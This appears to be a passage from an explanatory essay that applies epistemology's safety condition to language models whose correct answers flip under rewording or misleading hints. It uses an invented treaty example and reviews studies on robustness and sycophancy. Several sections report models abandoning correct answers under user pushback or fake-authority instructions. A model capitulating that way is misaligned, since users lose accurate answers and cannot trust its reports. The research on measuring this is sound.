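# When a Language Model's Correct Answers Are Easily Flipped: Graded, Contextual and Domain-Restricted Knowledge

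## Correct answers that flip, and why they are hard to call knowledge

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. It can answer a factual question correctly most of the time and still get it wrong when someone rewords the question, asks it in another language or puts a misleading remark before it. Such a correct answer is fragile, meaning that small changes to the prompt (the text the model receives) are enough to change it. Whether a model with a fragile answer knows the fact is a question for epistemology, the branch of philosophy that deals with knowledge. The question also matters outside philosophy, because people act on models' answers and anyone who accuses a model of lying must first show that it knew the correct answer.

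The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program then samples one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The model does not look the answer up unless a developer has attached a search tool.

The same question can therefore get different answers for two reasons. First, sampling usually involves chance, so the same prompt may produce the right year on one run and a wrong year on the next. A model's self-consistency is the share of repeated runs that agree. Second, changing the prompt can change the probabilities the model computes from it, so a likely answer may become unlikely even when chance is removed from sampling. A perturbation is a change to the prompt that leaves the correct answer the same, such as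 a paraphrase or a translation. Recent models still flip under perturbations. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that accuracy varies from one paraphrase to another, and *Believed but Not Said* (2026) describes two models that started with the same share of correct answers. Under pressure from other agents, one gave up 25% of them and the other 80%.

### An invented example

Suppose a tester wants to find out whether a model knows the year two states signed a minor treaty, and the right answer is 1887. The tester asks the question 100 times, under four elicitation conditions, or types of situation in which the question comes up. The treaty, the model and the figures are all made up.

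| Elicitation condition | Prompts | Correct answers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question in English, in varied wordings | 40 | 38 | 95% |
| Multiple choice | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| Question in another language | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| User first suggests a wrong year | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| All prompts | 100 | 76 | 76% |

The total of 76% reflects both the model and the tester's mix of prompts. If the four conditions had equal weight, the same model would score (95 + 100 + 60 + 30) / 4, or about 71%. A tester who used only direct English questions would report 95%.

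### True belief and knowledge

Whether this model knows the year depends on what knowledge requires beyond being right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* gives an example from Bertrand Russell. A woman looks at a clock that reads noon and believes it is noon. Her belief is true, and she has a good reason for it, since clocks are mostly right. But the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Hardly anyone would say she knows it is noon. If she had looked a few minutes later, she would have formed the same belief in the same way, and it would have been false. Edmund Gettier made the general point famous in 1963 with cases in which someone has a justified true belief but is right only by luck.

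The woman has beliefs, but it is less clear that a model does. For most purposes, it is enough that the model has a stable disposition to answer and reason as if something were true when nothing pushes it to say otherwise. Whether such a disposition is belief in the full human sense is an open question. In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, the philosopher Duncan Pritchard (2026) says it is not. He argues that generative AI mimics human reasoning without understanding the language it uses, and in this respect has more in common with a thermometer than with a liar. He is still willing to ask how easily its outputs go wrong, a question that also applies to thermometers.

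Researchers who work on language models had long used the word "know" rather freely. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) reviewed that usage against the philosophical literature and found inconsistencies and gaps. Their starting question was whether one can say that GPT-4, a leading model of the time, truly "knows" that the Earth is round. They formulated five definitions of knowledge for language models, and the formulations are their own:

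- Knowledge is true belief, with a demand that the belief cohere with the model's other beliefs.
- Knowledge is true belief with a justification.
- Knowledge is a state of its own kind, which a model has if it contains something like a store of known propositions.
- Knowledge is true belief that arises from intellectual virtue, a concern for truth above all.
- Knowledge is true belief that helps the model to make correct predictions.

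Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 100 professional philosophers and computer scientists about which definitions they preferred and whether language models know anything. The need for a survey suggests that the question was still unsettled in 2024. None of the five definitions takes into account how easily the model could have gone wrong, so they leave out what troubles us about both fragile answers and the stopped clock.

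### The safety condition

The condition that addresses this is called safety, which here has nothing to do with harmlessness. A belief is safe if, formed the way it was, it could not easily have been false. "Easily" refers to close cases, which are possible situations similar enough to the actual one that an error in them counts against safety. The woman's belief that it is noon is unsafe because looking at the dead clock at five past twelve is a close case, and she would be wrong in it.

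Three philosophers have done most to develop the idea, each in his own wording. For Ernest Sosa, as *Knowledge, Safety, and Questions* quotes him from 1999, a belief is safe if and only if the subject S "would not believe that p without it being the case that p". Sosa offered this in place of Robert Nozick's older sensitivity condition, which requires that if p were false, S would not believe it. A belief can be safe without being sensitive. Pritchard (2012), in *In defence of modest anti-luck epistemology*, borrows Sosa's example of a man who drops a bag of rubbish down a well-kept chute and believes, a moment later, that it has reached the basement. If the bag had snagged, he would believe the same thing, so his belief is not sensitive. But it is safe, because the bag could not easily have snagged, and most people would grant that he knows it is in the basement.

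Timothy Williamson wrote in 2000 that someone who knows "could not easily have been wrong in a similar case". Applying this condition requires some prior idea of what knowledge is, because which cases count as similar depends partly on whether one is inclined to credit the person with knowledge. Williamson accepts this circularity. In some of his formulations, the condition is also broader than Sosa's, because an error about a neighbouring proposition, reached on a similar basis, counts against the belief too.

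Pritchard's version starts from luck. A man is luckier if a sniper's bullet misses him by inches than if it misses by several feet, because less would have had to change for it to hit him. Pritchard likewise gives more weight to errors that could more easily have happened. For him, a safe belief stays true in all the very close cases in which the person forms it on the same basis, and in most of the other nearby ones. Sosa and Williamson allow no error in any close case. In the treaty example, if every rewording of the English question is a close case, the two failures in forty rule out knowledge by Sosa's and Williamson's standard. They may not rule it out by Pritchard's if the two wordings that failed are a little further off.

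These wordings deliberately leave out percentages. In *Probability and Danger*, Williamson (2009) calls the structure of safety "modal, not probabilistic", meaning that it concerns what could happen in close cases, not how often it does. In Pritchard's example, two women hold losing lottery tickets at odds of a million to one. Lottie concludes from the odds alone that she has lost, while Luttie reads the result in a reliable newspaper. A misprint is probably more likely than a win, so Lottie has the better chance of being right, yet we credit Luttie, not Lottie, with knowledge. Lottie would have been wrong if a few balls had fallen differently, whereas it would have taken a series of mishaps at the office for the newspaper to print a wrong number.

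Pritchard's 2026 article applies this to AI. A parachute that opens 99% of the time may still have a flaw that brings it close to failing on every jump. Its opening is then reliable but, in his word, fragile. He holds that generative AI is reliable but fragile in the same way. Its statements are mostly accurate, but it also invents facts and references without any sign that something is wrong. Because accuracy does not govern its output, it can easily give false answers, including where users don't expect them. Trusting a model is therefore not enough for knowledge, although a user who checks the answer may well end up knowing.

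The argument is persuasive about invented references but less persuasive as a judgement on every answer, because it treats generative AI as one source. In the treaty example, the model never fails on multiple choice but fails in 14 cases out of 20 after a misleading hint. The basis of its answer could be described broadly, as "asking the model", or narrowly, as "asking the model a multiple-choice question about this treaty". Errors that count against the answer under the broad description may not count under the narrow one. Epistemologists call the difficulty of choosing between such descriptions the generality problem, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that safety also faces it.

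Treaty dates raise a further difficulty for Sosa's wording, which counts a belief as unsafe if there is a close case in which the subject holds it and it is false. Because the signing is in the past, its year is the same in every close case, so a model that picked the correct year, 1887, at random would still pass. Mathematical truths raise the same problem, and for them *Knowledge, Safety, and Questions* proposes that a belief is safe only if the subject could not easily have believed a false answer to the same question. If a mathematician tosses a coin to decide whether to believe Fermat's Last Theorem and believes it because the coin lands heads, her belief could not have been false, but she would have answered the question wrongly if the coin had landed tails. Formally, a question is the set of its complete answers, which divide the possible worlds among them. "In which year did the two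 states sign?" has one such answer for each year, so a model that says 1887 but could easily have said 1889 fails the condition.

### Doubts about safety

Not everyone accepts that knowledge requires safety. Comesaña (2005) offers a counterexample in *Unsafe Knowledge*, which Mark McBride describes in full in his book chapter *Safety*. Andy is giving a Halloween party, and Judy stands at a crossroads to direct guests down the left road. Andy does not want Michael to come. If Michael turns up, Judy is to give him the same directions and then phone Andy, who will move the party to a house down the right road. One guest seriously considers coming disguised as Michael but decides against it at the last moment. Judy tells him to go left, and the party is there. Comesaña holds that the guest knows where the party is, although he could very easily have formed the same belief from the same source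 and been wrong.

The treaty example is a fairly close parallel. A user considers adding "I believe it was 1889", decides against it, and gets the right year. If Comesaña is right about the party, the mere fact that the other prompt would probably have produced an error does not show that this user failed to learn the date.

McBride defends a modified safety condition. He argues that once the guest has decided against the disguise, the situations in which he wears it are no longer close, so his belief is safe. If the guest had let a coin decide, the disguise would have remained a close possibility, but we would also be less inclined to say that he knows. This reply is reasonable for guests who make a decision. Users of language models may choose their phrasing by decision or by something more like a coin toss, and I doubt that the same is true of all of them.

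Comesaña recounts in *Sosa on Safety and Epistemic Frankfurt Cases* that Sosa later came to agree with the critics. In Sosa's own counterexample, a joker controls both the colour of a surface and the lighting. The joker shows a viewer a red surface in white light, but could as easily have shown a white surface in red light. Sosa is inclined to say that the viewer knows the surface is red. In his later theory, knowledge is a belief that is true because of the believer's competence, and a competence only needs to avoid easy error under the conditions normal for its use. Those conditions are familiar for human eyesight, but nobody has an equally firm idea of what they are for a language model, or whether they include a question that opens with a wrong suggestion.

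Piller (2019), in *Beware of Safety*, goes further and denies that safe belief, as epistemologists define it, serves any interest in finding things out. Someone who believes that a disaster is coming does not want that belief to remain true. An inquirer wants the right answer, whatever it turns out to be. Piller therefore distinguishes a belief that is safely true from a believer who is safe from error, and keeps only the second notion. His criticism has little effect on the treaty example, because the date is fixed and only the model's answer changes. We already needed to examine whether the model is safe from error on that question.

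### Neither "it knows" nor "it does not know"

Saying that the model simply does not know the year treats it like a model with no information about the treaty. Such a model would have to guess among a great many years and would not get the right one in 38 of 40 direct questions. This model did, so something in it encodes the date across many wordings.

The flat affirmation fares no better. A user who asks in the other language gets a wrong year in 8 cases out of 20, and one who begins with a mistaken date gets a wrong year more often than not. A historian who gave up a date that often, whenever a student misremembered it, would not pass for someone who knew it. (The historian might merely be polite, of course, and the model's wrong replies may likewise hide a disposition that has not changed.)

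A cut-off does not help either. If knowledge requires at least 75% correct answers, the model counts as knowing the year with 76 right answers in 100. Weighting the four conditions equally lowers its score to 71%, so it no longer counts as knowing the year, even though the model has not changed.

Four other classifications avoid the flat verdict. The first grades an answer by how safe it is, measured by how much error there is in close cases or how far away the nearest error is. The second, contextualism, holds that what "knows" expresses depends on the standards of the person using the word, so a quiz-setter may truly say that the model knows the year and an archivist may truly deny it. On the third, the interest-relative view, whether a subject knows depends partly on what is at stake for that subject, so an answer good enough for idle curiosity may fall short of knowledge when a court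 case depends on the date. The fourth restricts the claim to a stated range of questions, such as saying that the model knows the year when asked directly in English without a misleading hint.

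## How fragile answers are detected

All four classifications start from a record of the prompts the model received, its answers, and whether each answer was right. KScope, a framework that gives a model one of several knowledge statuses on each question, starts from the same kind of record. In the treaty example, the record is the table of 100 prompts, and its quality depends on how well the tester chose the prompts and marked the replies. Even an accurate record needs careful reading, because some changes to a prompt give the model a reason to answer differently.

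### Why repeating one prompt is not enough

The easiest test is to measure self-consistency on a single prompt, but this takes more samples than one might expect. A model that answers a prompt wrongly 39% of the time will still give six right answers in a row about once in twenty attempts, so six out of six is weak evidence of reliability even on that prompt. Thirty out of thirty makes an error rate above 10% unlikely.

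Sampling the same prompt more times doesn't show how a model will answer other prompts, though. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, put harmless instructions before trivia questions that three small models from 2024 had answered correctly six times out of six. When the instructions were realistic requests or appeals for accuracy, between 3.7% and 11.9% of the answers became wrong, depending on the model and the question set. One model had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it named the Arctic fox after being told to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

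Misleading context does far more damage. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, collected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters had answered correctly in all 30 samples. They then preceded each question with a transcript in which invented AI systems all gave the same plausible wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. All 995 original answers had perfect self-consistency scores, so the scores could not have predicted which answers would stay correct.

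### Asking about neighbouring facts

Xu and colleagues looked for a measure that could detect fragile answers. They proposed that a correct answer is harder to flip if the model also knows related facts. In one case, a model answered every time that a certain railroad started in Belfast, a city in Waldo County, Maine, but on a separate question it denied that Belfast is in Waldo County. A passage that placed another stop, Burnham Junction, in that county then made the model name Burnham Junction as the starting point.

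Their score, Neighbor-Consistency Belief (NCB), combines the share of correct answers to the target question with the shares for *m* neighbouring questions:

NCB = p(target) × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Suppose the treaty model gives 1887 in every sample of one fixed prompt, so its share for the target is 1.0. The tester adds three neighbouring questions, about who signed the treaty, which dispute it settled and whether it came before a certain war. The model gets these right in 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 of the samples. The score is 1.0 × (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2)^(1/3), or about 0.45. An ordinary average of the neighbours would be 0.53. The geometric mean is lower because it gives more weight to low values, and a single neighbour that the model never gets right brings the score to zero.

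The formula comes from a simplified Bayesian argument, which assumes that the model's knowledge of a fact is either structured (connected to related facts) or unstructured (memorised in isolation). After the model has answered everything correctly, the odds that its knowledge is structured are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the answers' probability under structured knowledge to their probability under unstructured knowledge. The model gets the target right in either case, so the target cancels out. A model with structured knowledge should also get nearly all the neighbours right, whereas one with unstructured knowledge should do little better than chance. The ratio therefore depends on the neighbours, and NCB is a computable proxy for that ratio.

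NCB is more useful for ranking facts, which is how Xu and colleagues use it, because the score is not itself a probability. Many of the neighbouring questions have yes-or-no answers, and a model that guessed at all of those would score about 0.5, which is higher than the treaty model's score in the worked example.

The test set contains 2,000 questions with an average of nearly eight neighbours each. Each of four models was tested only on the questions it answered with perfect self-consistency. In the peer test, the model first read replies from other systems that either gave a wrong answer or stated true but irrelevant facts about a wrong candidate, for instance about Leibniz when the answer was Newton. In the source test, similar material came from a forum post, a blog or a biography supposedly published in *Nature*. The table compares results after a single piece of interfering text for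 the 35% of questions with the highest NCB scores and the 35% with the lowest.

| Model | Peer test: accuracy lost, high scorers | Peer test: accuracy lost, low scorers | Source test: accuracy lost, high scorers | Source test: accuracy lost, low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.0% | 25.7% | 12.8% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 17.6% | 28.8% | 14.6% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 11.3% | 22.6% | 12.3% | 22.1% |
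| OLMo-2-32B | 18.7% | 28.3% | 11.8% | 19.3% |

Low scorers lose more than high scorers in every row, so the neighbours provide information that repetition does not. But high scorers still lose between 11% and 19%, so a high score does not guarantee a stable answer. The high-scoring facts also tend to be better known and easier, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to structure rather than fame. Asking the model to reconsider its answer in a second turn reduced the loss in nearly every setting. For Qwen3's low scorers in the peer test, it fell from 28.8% to 16.0%. Step-by-step reasoning was less reliable, and it raised the loss for Qwen2.5's low scorers from 25.7% to 31.6%.

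These losses are all far smaller than the pilot's 66 points. Part of the reason, found in the paper's appendix, is that every peer in the pilot backed the same wrong answer, while the figures in the table come from one interfering item. Unanimity cannot be the whole explanation, because Qwen3 still got 62% right among low scorers and 81% among high scorers when all the peers in the later peer test agreed on the wrong answer. The appendix does not give the number of peers in the pilot. The questions may also have differed, since the pilot used 995 and the later tests used roughly 700 for the same model. The pilot's figure of 33.8% is best taken as the result of one severe condition, and it does not show that two thirds of a model's consistent answers are fragile in ordinary use.

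Another approach uses the model's internal state. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, tested 16 models on 4,411 facts and mathematical problems. They recorded the model's internal state just before it answered the original question and versions with another wording, format, context or language. After removing the shift that all items shared, they measured how far each item's state had moved. They then checked the model's answers under a type of change that they had not used to measure stability. Among items that Qwen2.5-7B had first answered correctly, it got 83.8% right if the internal state was stable and 66.3% if it was not. Larger models were not consistently more stable. The method requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders lack for most commercial systems.

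### How often newer models flip

Ordinary rewording has become a minor problem for stronger models. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tested four models on 4,473 altered versions of 100 grade-school mathematics problems. Its stability score is the share of correct answers, weighted so that versions with more altered text count for more. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.98 on the original problems, 0.97 under paraphrase and 0.99 under changes of format. Contradictory instructions, which ranged from a mild suggestion to a fake administrator's command, lowered its score to 0.87. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 0.94 to 0.92 under paraphrase but to 0.74 under contradictory instructions. The weaker GPT-4o mini was also affected by padding, and fell from 0.89 to 0.65 when the problem came with a lot of unnecessary material.

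These four models were no longer the newest in August 2026, and a model can recalculate a sum but not a treaty date. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), Huang and Zhang tested eleven models, including newer ones such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Sycophancy is the tendency to go along with whatever the user seems to think. In each trial, the model saw a question, its own earlier answer and one line of pushback, then answered again. Control trials were the same but without the pushback. The effect of the pushback is the flip rate with it minus the flip rate without it.

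The subtraction matters because random sampling also flips answers. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) reports that, for two of the three commercial models compared, reordering the options in a multiple-choice question changed the answer about as often as asking the same question again. A tester who had only reordered the options would have attributed these changes to the order, when they were largely due to chance.

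Most of Huang and Zhang's trials used short moral stories for which they assumed no correct verdict, so the results show how often the models changed their verdicts, not how often they were wrong. When the user voiced the opposite opinion with fair confidence, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often than in the control. When the user mildly disputed the verdict without offering another, the difference was only 4.7 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the challenge had the larger effect, at 21.7 points versus 13.1 for the opinion. Neither shifted Claude Opus 5's verdicts. A single flip rate for "pushback" would therefore rank the models differently depending on which kind of pushback the tester used.

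The same trials confirm on newer models that self-consistency helps detect fragile answers but is not enough on its own. Flips were far more common where a model's first answers were nearly evenly split. But even on stories where all 21 first answers agreed, the user's opinion made Claude Sonnet 5 change its verdict 17.5 percentage points more often than the control did.

### When the scoring is at fault

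Some apparent flips are caused by the scoring method. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models the same questions under 12 prompt templates. When they scored answers by the probabilities the model assigned to each option, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on a set of school science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When another language model instead judged whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. They conclude that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts is an artefact of rigid scoring.

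That conclusion holds better for average accuracy than for single answers. A model can score 80% under two templates and get different questions right each time. Human raters checked 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, and the verdict flipped at least once across 12 templates for 27% of the questions. The share was 12% for short factual questions and 48% for very hard science questions. The 73% that never flipped includes questions the model always got wrong, so the share of fragile answers among those it sometimes got right must be higher than 27%.

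Language models that act as judges also make mistakes. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) compares such a judge with a human and finds that the judge gave too little credit for correct answers, so the measured rate of giving in was, if anything, too high. Seven of 12 replies that the judge called unclear plainly contained the right answer. The study also has a separate category for replies that withdraw an answer without replacing it, and checks whether such replies really abandon the answer or only object to how the user pushed back. The treaty tester would need similar care, because a program that takes the first year in a reply as the answer would mark "You may be thinking of 1889, but the treaty dates from 1887" as wrong.

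### Persuaded or merely disturbed

A flip that survives all these checks may still not count against knowledge. Suppose a historian knows that a treaty dates from 1887, then reads in a standard reference work that it dates from 1889. If she changes her answer, she has reasonably trusted a source that happened to be wrong, and her memory has not failed. Similarly, a model is persuaded if it changes its answer because the added text is evidence for another one. It is disturbed if the change comes from something irrelevant to the answer, such as a typing error or a mention of 1889 in an unrelated context.

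*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) makes a related distinction between unsupported yielding, in which the model gives up a right answer although the user has supplied no new information, and rational updating, in which evidence leads it to correct a wrong answer. The historian fits neither definition, because she gives up a right answer on good but misleading evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) covers her case, because it judges a change of answer by the support available at the time and not by whether the new answer is true.

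One study took multiple-choice questions that four recent models, two from the GPT-5.6 series and two from the Claude 5 series, had answered correctly, and added a sentence in favour of a wrong option. The models followed the sentence more often when it cited an expert or a textbook than when it gave only the user's belief, and more often as the stated accuracy of the source rose from 20% to 90%. This is good evidence of persuasion, because there is no obvious reason why the effect of a mere disturbance should grow with the credibility of the source.

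It remains possible that the model only pretends to agree, like the historian who humours a student. Shapira and colleagues tested this by telling the models that the user would never see the answer and that only a private grader would. The user's false belief had about the same effect as before, which makes politeness an unlikely explanation for most of these flips. (Tests for lying need a firmer answer on this point, and they come up later.)

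Models can still be persuaded too easily. In another comparison, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time and a credible source's suggestion 98% of the time. Claude Opus 5 did so 21% and 27% of the time. In half of the cases, the model had started with a wrong answer and the suggestion was correct, so these figures are not error rates. Sonnet 5 seems to give an unsupported opinion far too much weight, but Opus 5 also rejected many valid corrections. A low flip rate may therefore reflect resistance to correction as much as secure knowledge.

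A model may have a high flip rate because it rechecks its answers or because it gives way to the user, and what it does before changing an answer can help to tell these cases apart. In arithmetic trials, Huang and Zhang found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 often responded to pushback by redoing the calculation. Its replies included written working 15% of the time without pushback and 70% to 91% of the time under most forms of polite pushback, and the great majority of the replies with working ended on the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5, which would also show a high flip rate, mostly just gave way. When the user voiced the opposite opinion, 98% of its replies without written working changed sides, and it abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones.

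How far a remark should move a model depends on what the model believed before and how reliable the speaker is. *BASIL* (2025) uses Bayes' rule as the standard. In the treaty example, suppose the model's credence, or degree of belief, is 0.95 for 1887 and 0.01 for 1889, so the odds are 95 to 1 in favour of 1887. Suppose also that users who volunteer a year are right 70% of the time, and that one in ten of those who are wrong would pick 1889. The remark "I believe it was 1889" is then 0.7 / (0.3 × 0.1), or about 23, times as likely if 1889 is correct as if 1887 is. The odds fall to roughly 4 to 1, still in favour of 1887, so the model should keep its answer with less confidence. If the year comes instead from a reference work that is right 99% of the time, and one in ten of its errors would be 1889, the statement is 990 times as likely if 1889 is correct. The odds become about 10 to 1 in favour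 of 1889, and the model should switch.

In the running example, the model gave the right year in only 6 of the 20 prompts that began with a wrong suggestion. One of the 14 errors is expected because the model also fails on 5% of direct English questions. Whether the other 13 count against it depends on what the users wrote. If they only voiced a belief, the model gave their word too much weight, at least under the figures just assumed. The errors then count, because users are often mistaken and can easily lead the model to a wrong answer. However, these errors do not show that the model lacked the date, and the tester should list them separately from the 8 failures in the other language, where the prompts gave no reason to change the answer. A few more prompts would show whether the users' suggestions persuaded the model. If a sentence about a house built in 1889 produces as many errors as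 the user's suggestion, the suggestion only distracted the model.

If the users had instead quoted a reference work, switching to 1889 would have been reasonable. The tester could then exclude those 20 prompts, and the model's score would rise from 76% (76 of 100) to 87.5% (70 of 80).

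## Degrees of safety and degrees of knowledge

Both of these percentages weight every prompt equally. There are several other ways to calculate a degree of safety from the tester's record, and they can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

### Three measures of one record

The simplest measure is the share of close cases in which the model is right. If all 100 prompts in the treaty example count as close cases, that share is 0.76.

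A second measure weights each elicitation condition by how often it occurs in use. Suppose that 70% of the people who ask about the treaty put a direct question in English, and that the other three conditions account for 10% each. The weighted share is then

0.7 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 1.00 + 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.855

This figure depends on the users' mix of prompts rather than the tester's. If 60% of users asked in the other language, 30% asked directly in English and 5% fell under each of the remaining conditions, the same model would score 0.71.

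The third measure is the share of right answers in the worst condition. Here it is 0.30, for the prompts that begin with a wrong suggestion. This measure needs no weights, so it suits a tester who doesn't know how people will use the model or who expects some of them to mislead it. But it often rests on few prompts, and 6 right answers out of 20 are compatible with a true share between about 12% and 54%. Adding conditions can also lower the measure but never raise it, so a thorough tester can make a model look worse than a careless one does.

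Strict safety, which allows no error in any close case, is more demanding than any of these. The model fails this standard because of the two English wordings it got wrong, and a model that got 39 of the 40 wrong would be judged the same way.

Haicheng Zhao's *How to Play the Lottery Safely?* (2020) also describes a weak condition, which requires truth only in most close cases. The treaty answer meets this condition, with 76 right answers in 100. If the very close cases include all the direct wordings, the answer fails Pritchard's condition, which allows no error in very close cases.

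A second invented model shows how far the measures and the conditions can come apart.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question in English | 38 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Multiple choice | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Question in another language | 12 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| User first suggests a wrong year | 6 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Plain share | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Weighted share | 0.855 | 0.85 |
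| Worst condition | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Meets Pritchard's condition | No | Yes |

The first model scores better on all three measures, but only the second meets Pritchard's condition, because all its errors lie in more distant possible worlds. None of the three measures takes that distance into account. By contrast, Blome-Tillmann reports in *Gradability and Knowledge* that the philosopher Keith DeRose defines the strength of someone's position by how far out among possible worlds their belief stays true. The second model is in a stronger position by that standard. To apply it, a tester would have to rank the perturbations by how large a change each one makes. A new wording is surely a smaller change than a translation, but it is less obvious whether a translation is a smaller change than a misleading hint.

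### Why a rare error can still be a close one

Distance matters because a very improbable error can still count against safety, as in the case of Lottie and her lottery ticket. Williamson connects such cases with a more general puzzle about how many small risks add up to a large one. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of being right about each of 100 unrelated dates. Its chance of being right about all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If a probability of 95% were enough for knowledge, the model could know each date without knowing the whole list, even though the list follows from the dates by simple deduction.

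By contrast, beliefs deduced from safe beliefs are also safe. If no close case contains an error about any one of the dates, then no close case contains an error in the list. This is one reason Williamson separates the absence of danger from a low probability of error.

The drawback is that a low probability of error does not remove the danger of error, as Dutant (2010) notes in *Two Notions Of Safety*. Language models are more like lotteries than people are, because sampling a token is a random draw. One model might give a wrong year once in 1,000 answers to any prompt, purely because of the random draw. Another might always pick the most probable token and be right about the treaty unless a transmission fault has garbled the prompt, which happens to one prompt in 500.

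The second model is wrong twice as often, but its answer would have been wrong only if the prompt had been damaged on the way. The first model would have given a wrong year in response to a normal prompt if the random number had been slightly different. If a few balls falling differently is enough to make Lottie's belief unsafe, the first model's answer is unsafe for the same reason, despite its lower error rate.

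A sampler can in principle pick any token with a non-zero probability, and nearly every token has one. If every outcome with some chance of happening were a close case, no sampled answer would be safe. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio's *Knowledge and Objective Chance* describes the same problem for a dropped marble. Quantum physics gives the marble a minute chance of tunnelling through the floor, yet a person who drops it knows where it will land. Anyone who explains knowledge by safety must therefore deny that every outcome with a non-zero chance is close.

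That denial may not be enough, since it is natural to think that an event with a high chance could easily happen. Suppose an enormous number of people each drop a marble and each believe that it will land on the floor. With enough people, there is a high chance that at least one marble will tunnel. There is then a close case in which one does, and in that case the person who dropped it is wrong. So at least one of these people does not know where their marble will land, although the number of strangers dropping marbles elsewhere should make no difference to what anyone knows.

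The same arithmetic applies to a test of a language model. If a model gives 5,000 answers, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.999^5000, or more than 99%. A defender of safety must either accept that at least one answer is unsafe, even if the model gets them all right, or hold that an almost certain event is not a close possibility. Neither option is attractive. A tester who reports the share of right answers doesn't have to choose, which is a practical advantage of the graded measures.

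Haicheng Zhao objects to the appeal to distance itself. He imagines a lottery machine that holds 100 numbered balls and will release three. Lottie's ticket includes the number 13, and she concludes from the odds that she will lose. Then a strange chemical effect makes ball 13 swell until it no longer fits through the chute. For her to win, someone would now have to open the machine, notice the ball and deal with it in time. Her winning has become a remote possibility, so Pritchard's condition would now count her belief as safe, along with the same belief held by every other player who picked 13. Zhao points out that it would be bizarre if these players suddenly knew they would lose while everyone else remained ignorant. He proposes adding a condition about whether the believer is aware of nearby possibilities of error.

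Zhao also discusses Sosa (2015), who instead accepts weak safety and concludes that Lottie does know that she will lose. Sosa suggests that people deny this because they confuse safety with sensitivity. Her belief is not sensitive, because she would hold it even if she had the winning ticket. Zhao replies that the belief about the rubbish bag in the chute is not sensitive either, yet hardly anyone hesitates to call it knowledge. This is a good reply, since the supposed confusion should affect both cases.

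Suppose a model is asked for the year of a treaty, and the only wrong answer it ever gives is 1889. If its operator installs a filter that happens to block the string "1889", a wrong answer becomes a remote possibility, even though the model has learnt nothing about the treaty. Degrees of safety, however they are measured, therefore belong to the whole arrangement of model, sampler, filter and typical users. Someone who only wants the right year needs to know how safe that whole arrangement is, but its safety is a poor guide to what the model itself has learnt.

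Dutant's article offers a way to discount such accidents. Sharon sees a rock that looks like a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one behind the rock, where it always hides because the rock is shaped like a sheep. In these circumstances she could not easily have been wrong, yet she does not seem to know. Dutant distinguishes what could easily have happened in the particular circumstances from what happens in a range of normal variations on them. It would be normal for there to be no sheep behind a rock, and for there to be no filter on the string "1889", so in the second sense the errors could still easily have happened. He is not sure that the second sense is the one that matters, however. If the first does, the common verdicts about such examples are mistaken.

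For the treaty record, the weighted share is closer to Dutant's second sense, because it covers the situations in which people typically ask the question. Asking what one user might have typed a moment ago uses the first sense.

Some philosophers doubt that closeness matters once the probabilities are known. Yang (2019) argues that the defenders of closeness have given no reason to worry about it, and *Lotteries, Possible Worlds, and Probability* (2022) denies that it explains lottery cases any better than probability does. The two views agree on most of the treaty model's errors, which could easily happen and are also likely to, like the breakdown of an unreliable old car (an example from *The Philosophers' Magazine*). A share of 30% after a wrong suggestion is a bad result on either view. The views differ on rare random errors, such as the one in 1,000 above.

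### Answers that could not have been false

A belief in a fixed truth, such as a past date or the result of a sum, passes any test applied only to that belief, even if the believer guessed. A measure of safety has the same problem if the tester counts only the prompts on which the treaty model said 1887. The model was right on all 76 of those prompts, so its degree of safety would be 1. A model that said 1887 on only one of 1,000 prompts would also score 1. The three measures avoid this problem because they divide by all the prompts, whatever year the model gave, and so take into account the other answers that the same method could have produced.

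Dutant holds that a person knows something only if they could not easily have formed any false belief by the same method. His example shows why the condition covers any false belief. Primo believes that a number is prime if its digits add up to a prime. Someone writes down 47 and asks him whether that number is prime. He adds 4 and 7, gets 11, and says yes. In another version, the writer asks, "Have I written a prime number?", and Primo again says yes. The writer could easily have written 49, whose digits add up to 13, and Primo would have wrongly given the same answer. The second belief could therefore easily have been false, while the first could not, because 47 is necessarily prime. Yet Primo makes the same mistake both times and surely knows in neither case. Dutant's condition excludes both answers, because Primo's method could easily have led him to a false belief.

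If a model answers 156 to 12 × 13, this means also testing it on 12 × 14 and 13 × 17. Xu and colleagues' consistency score uses neighbouring questions in a similar way for historical facts.

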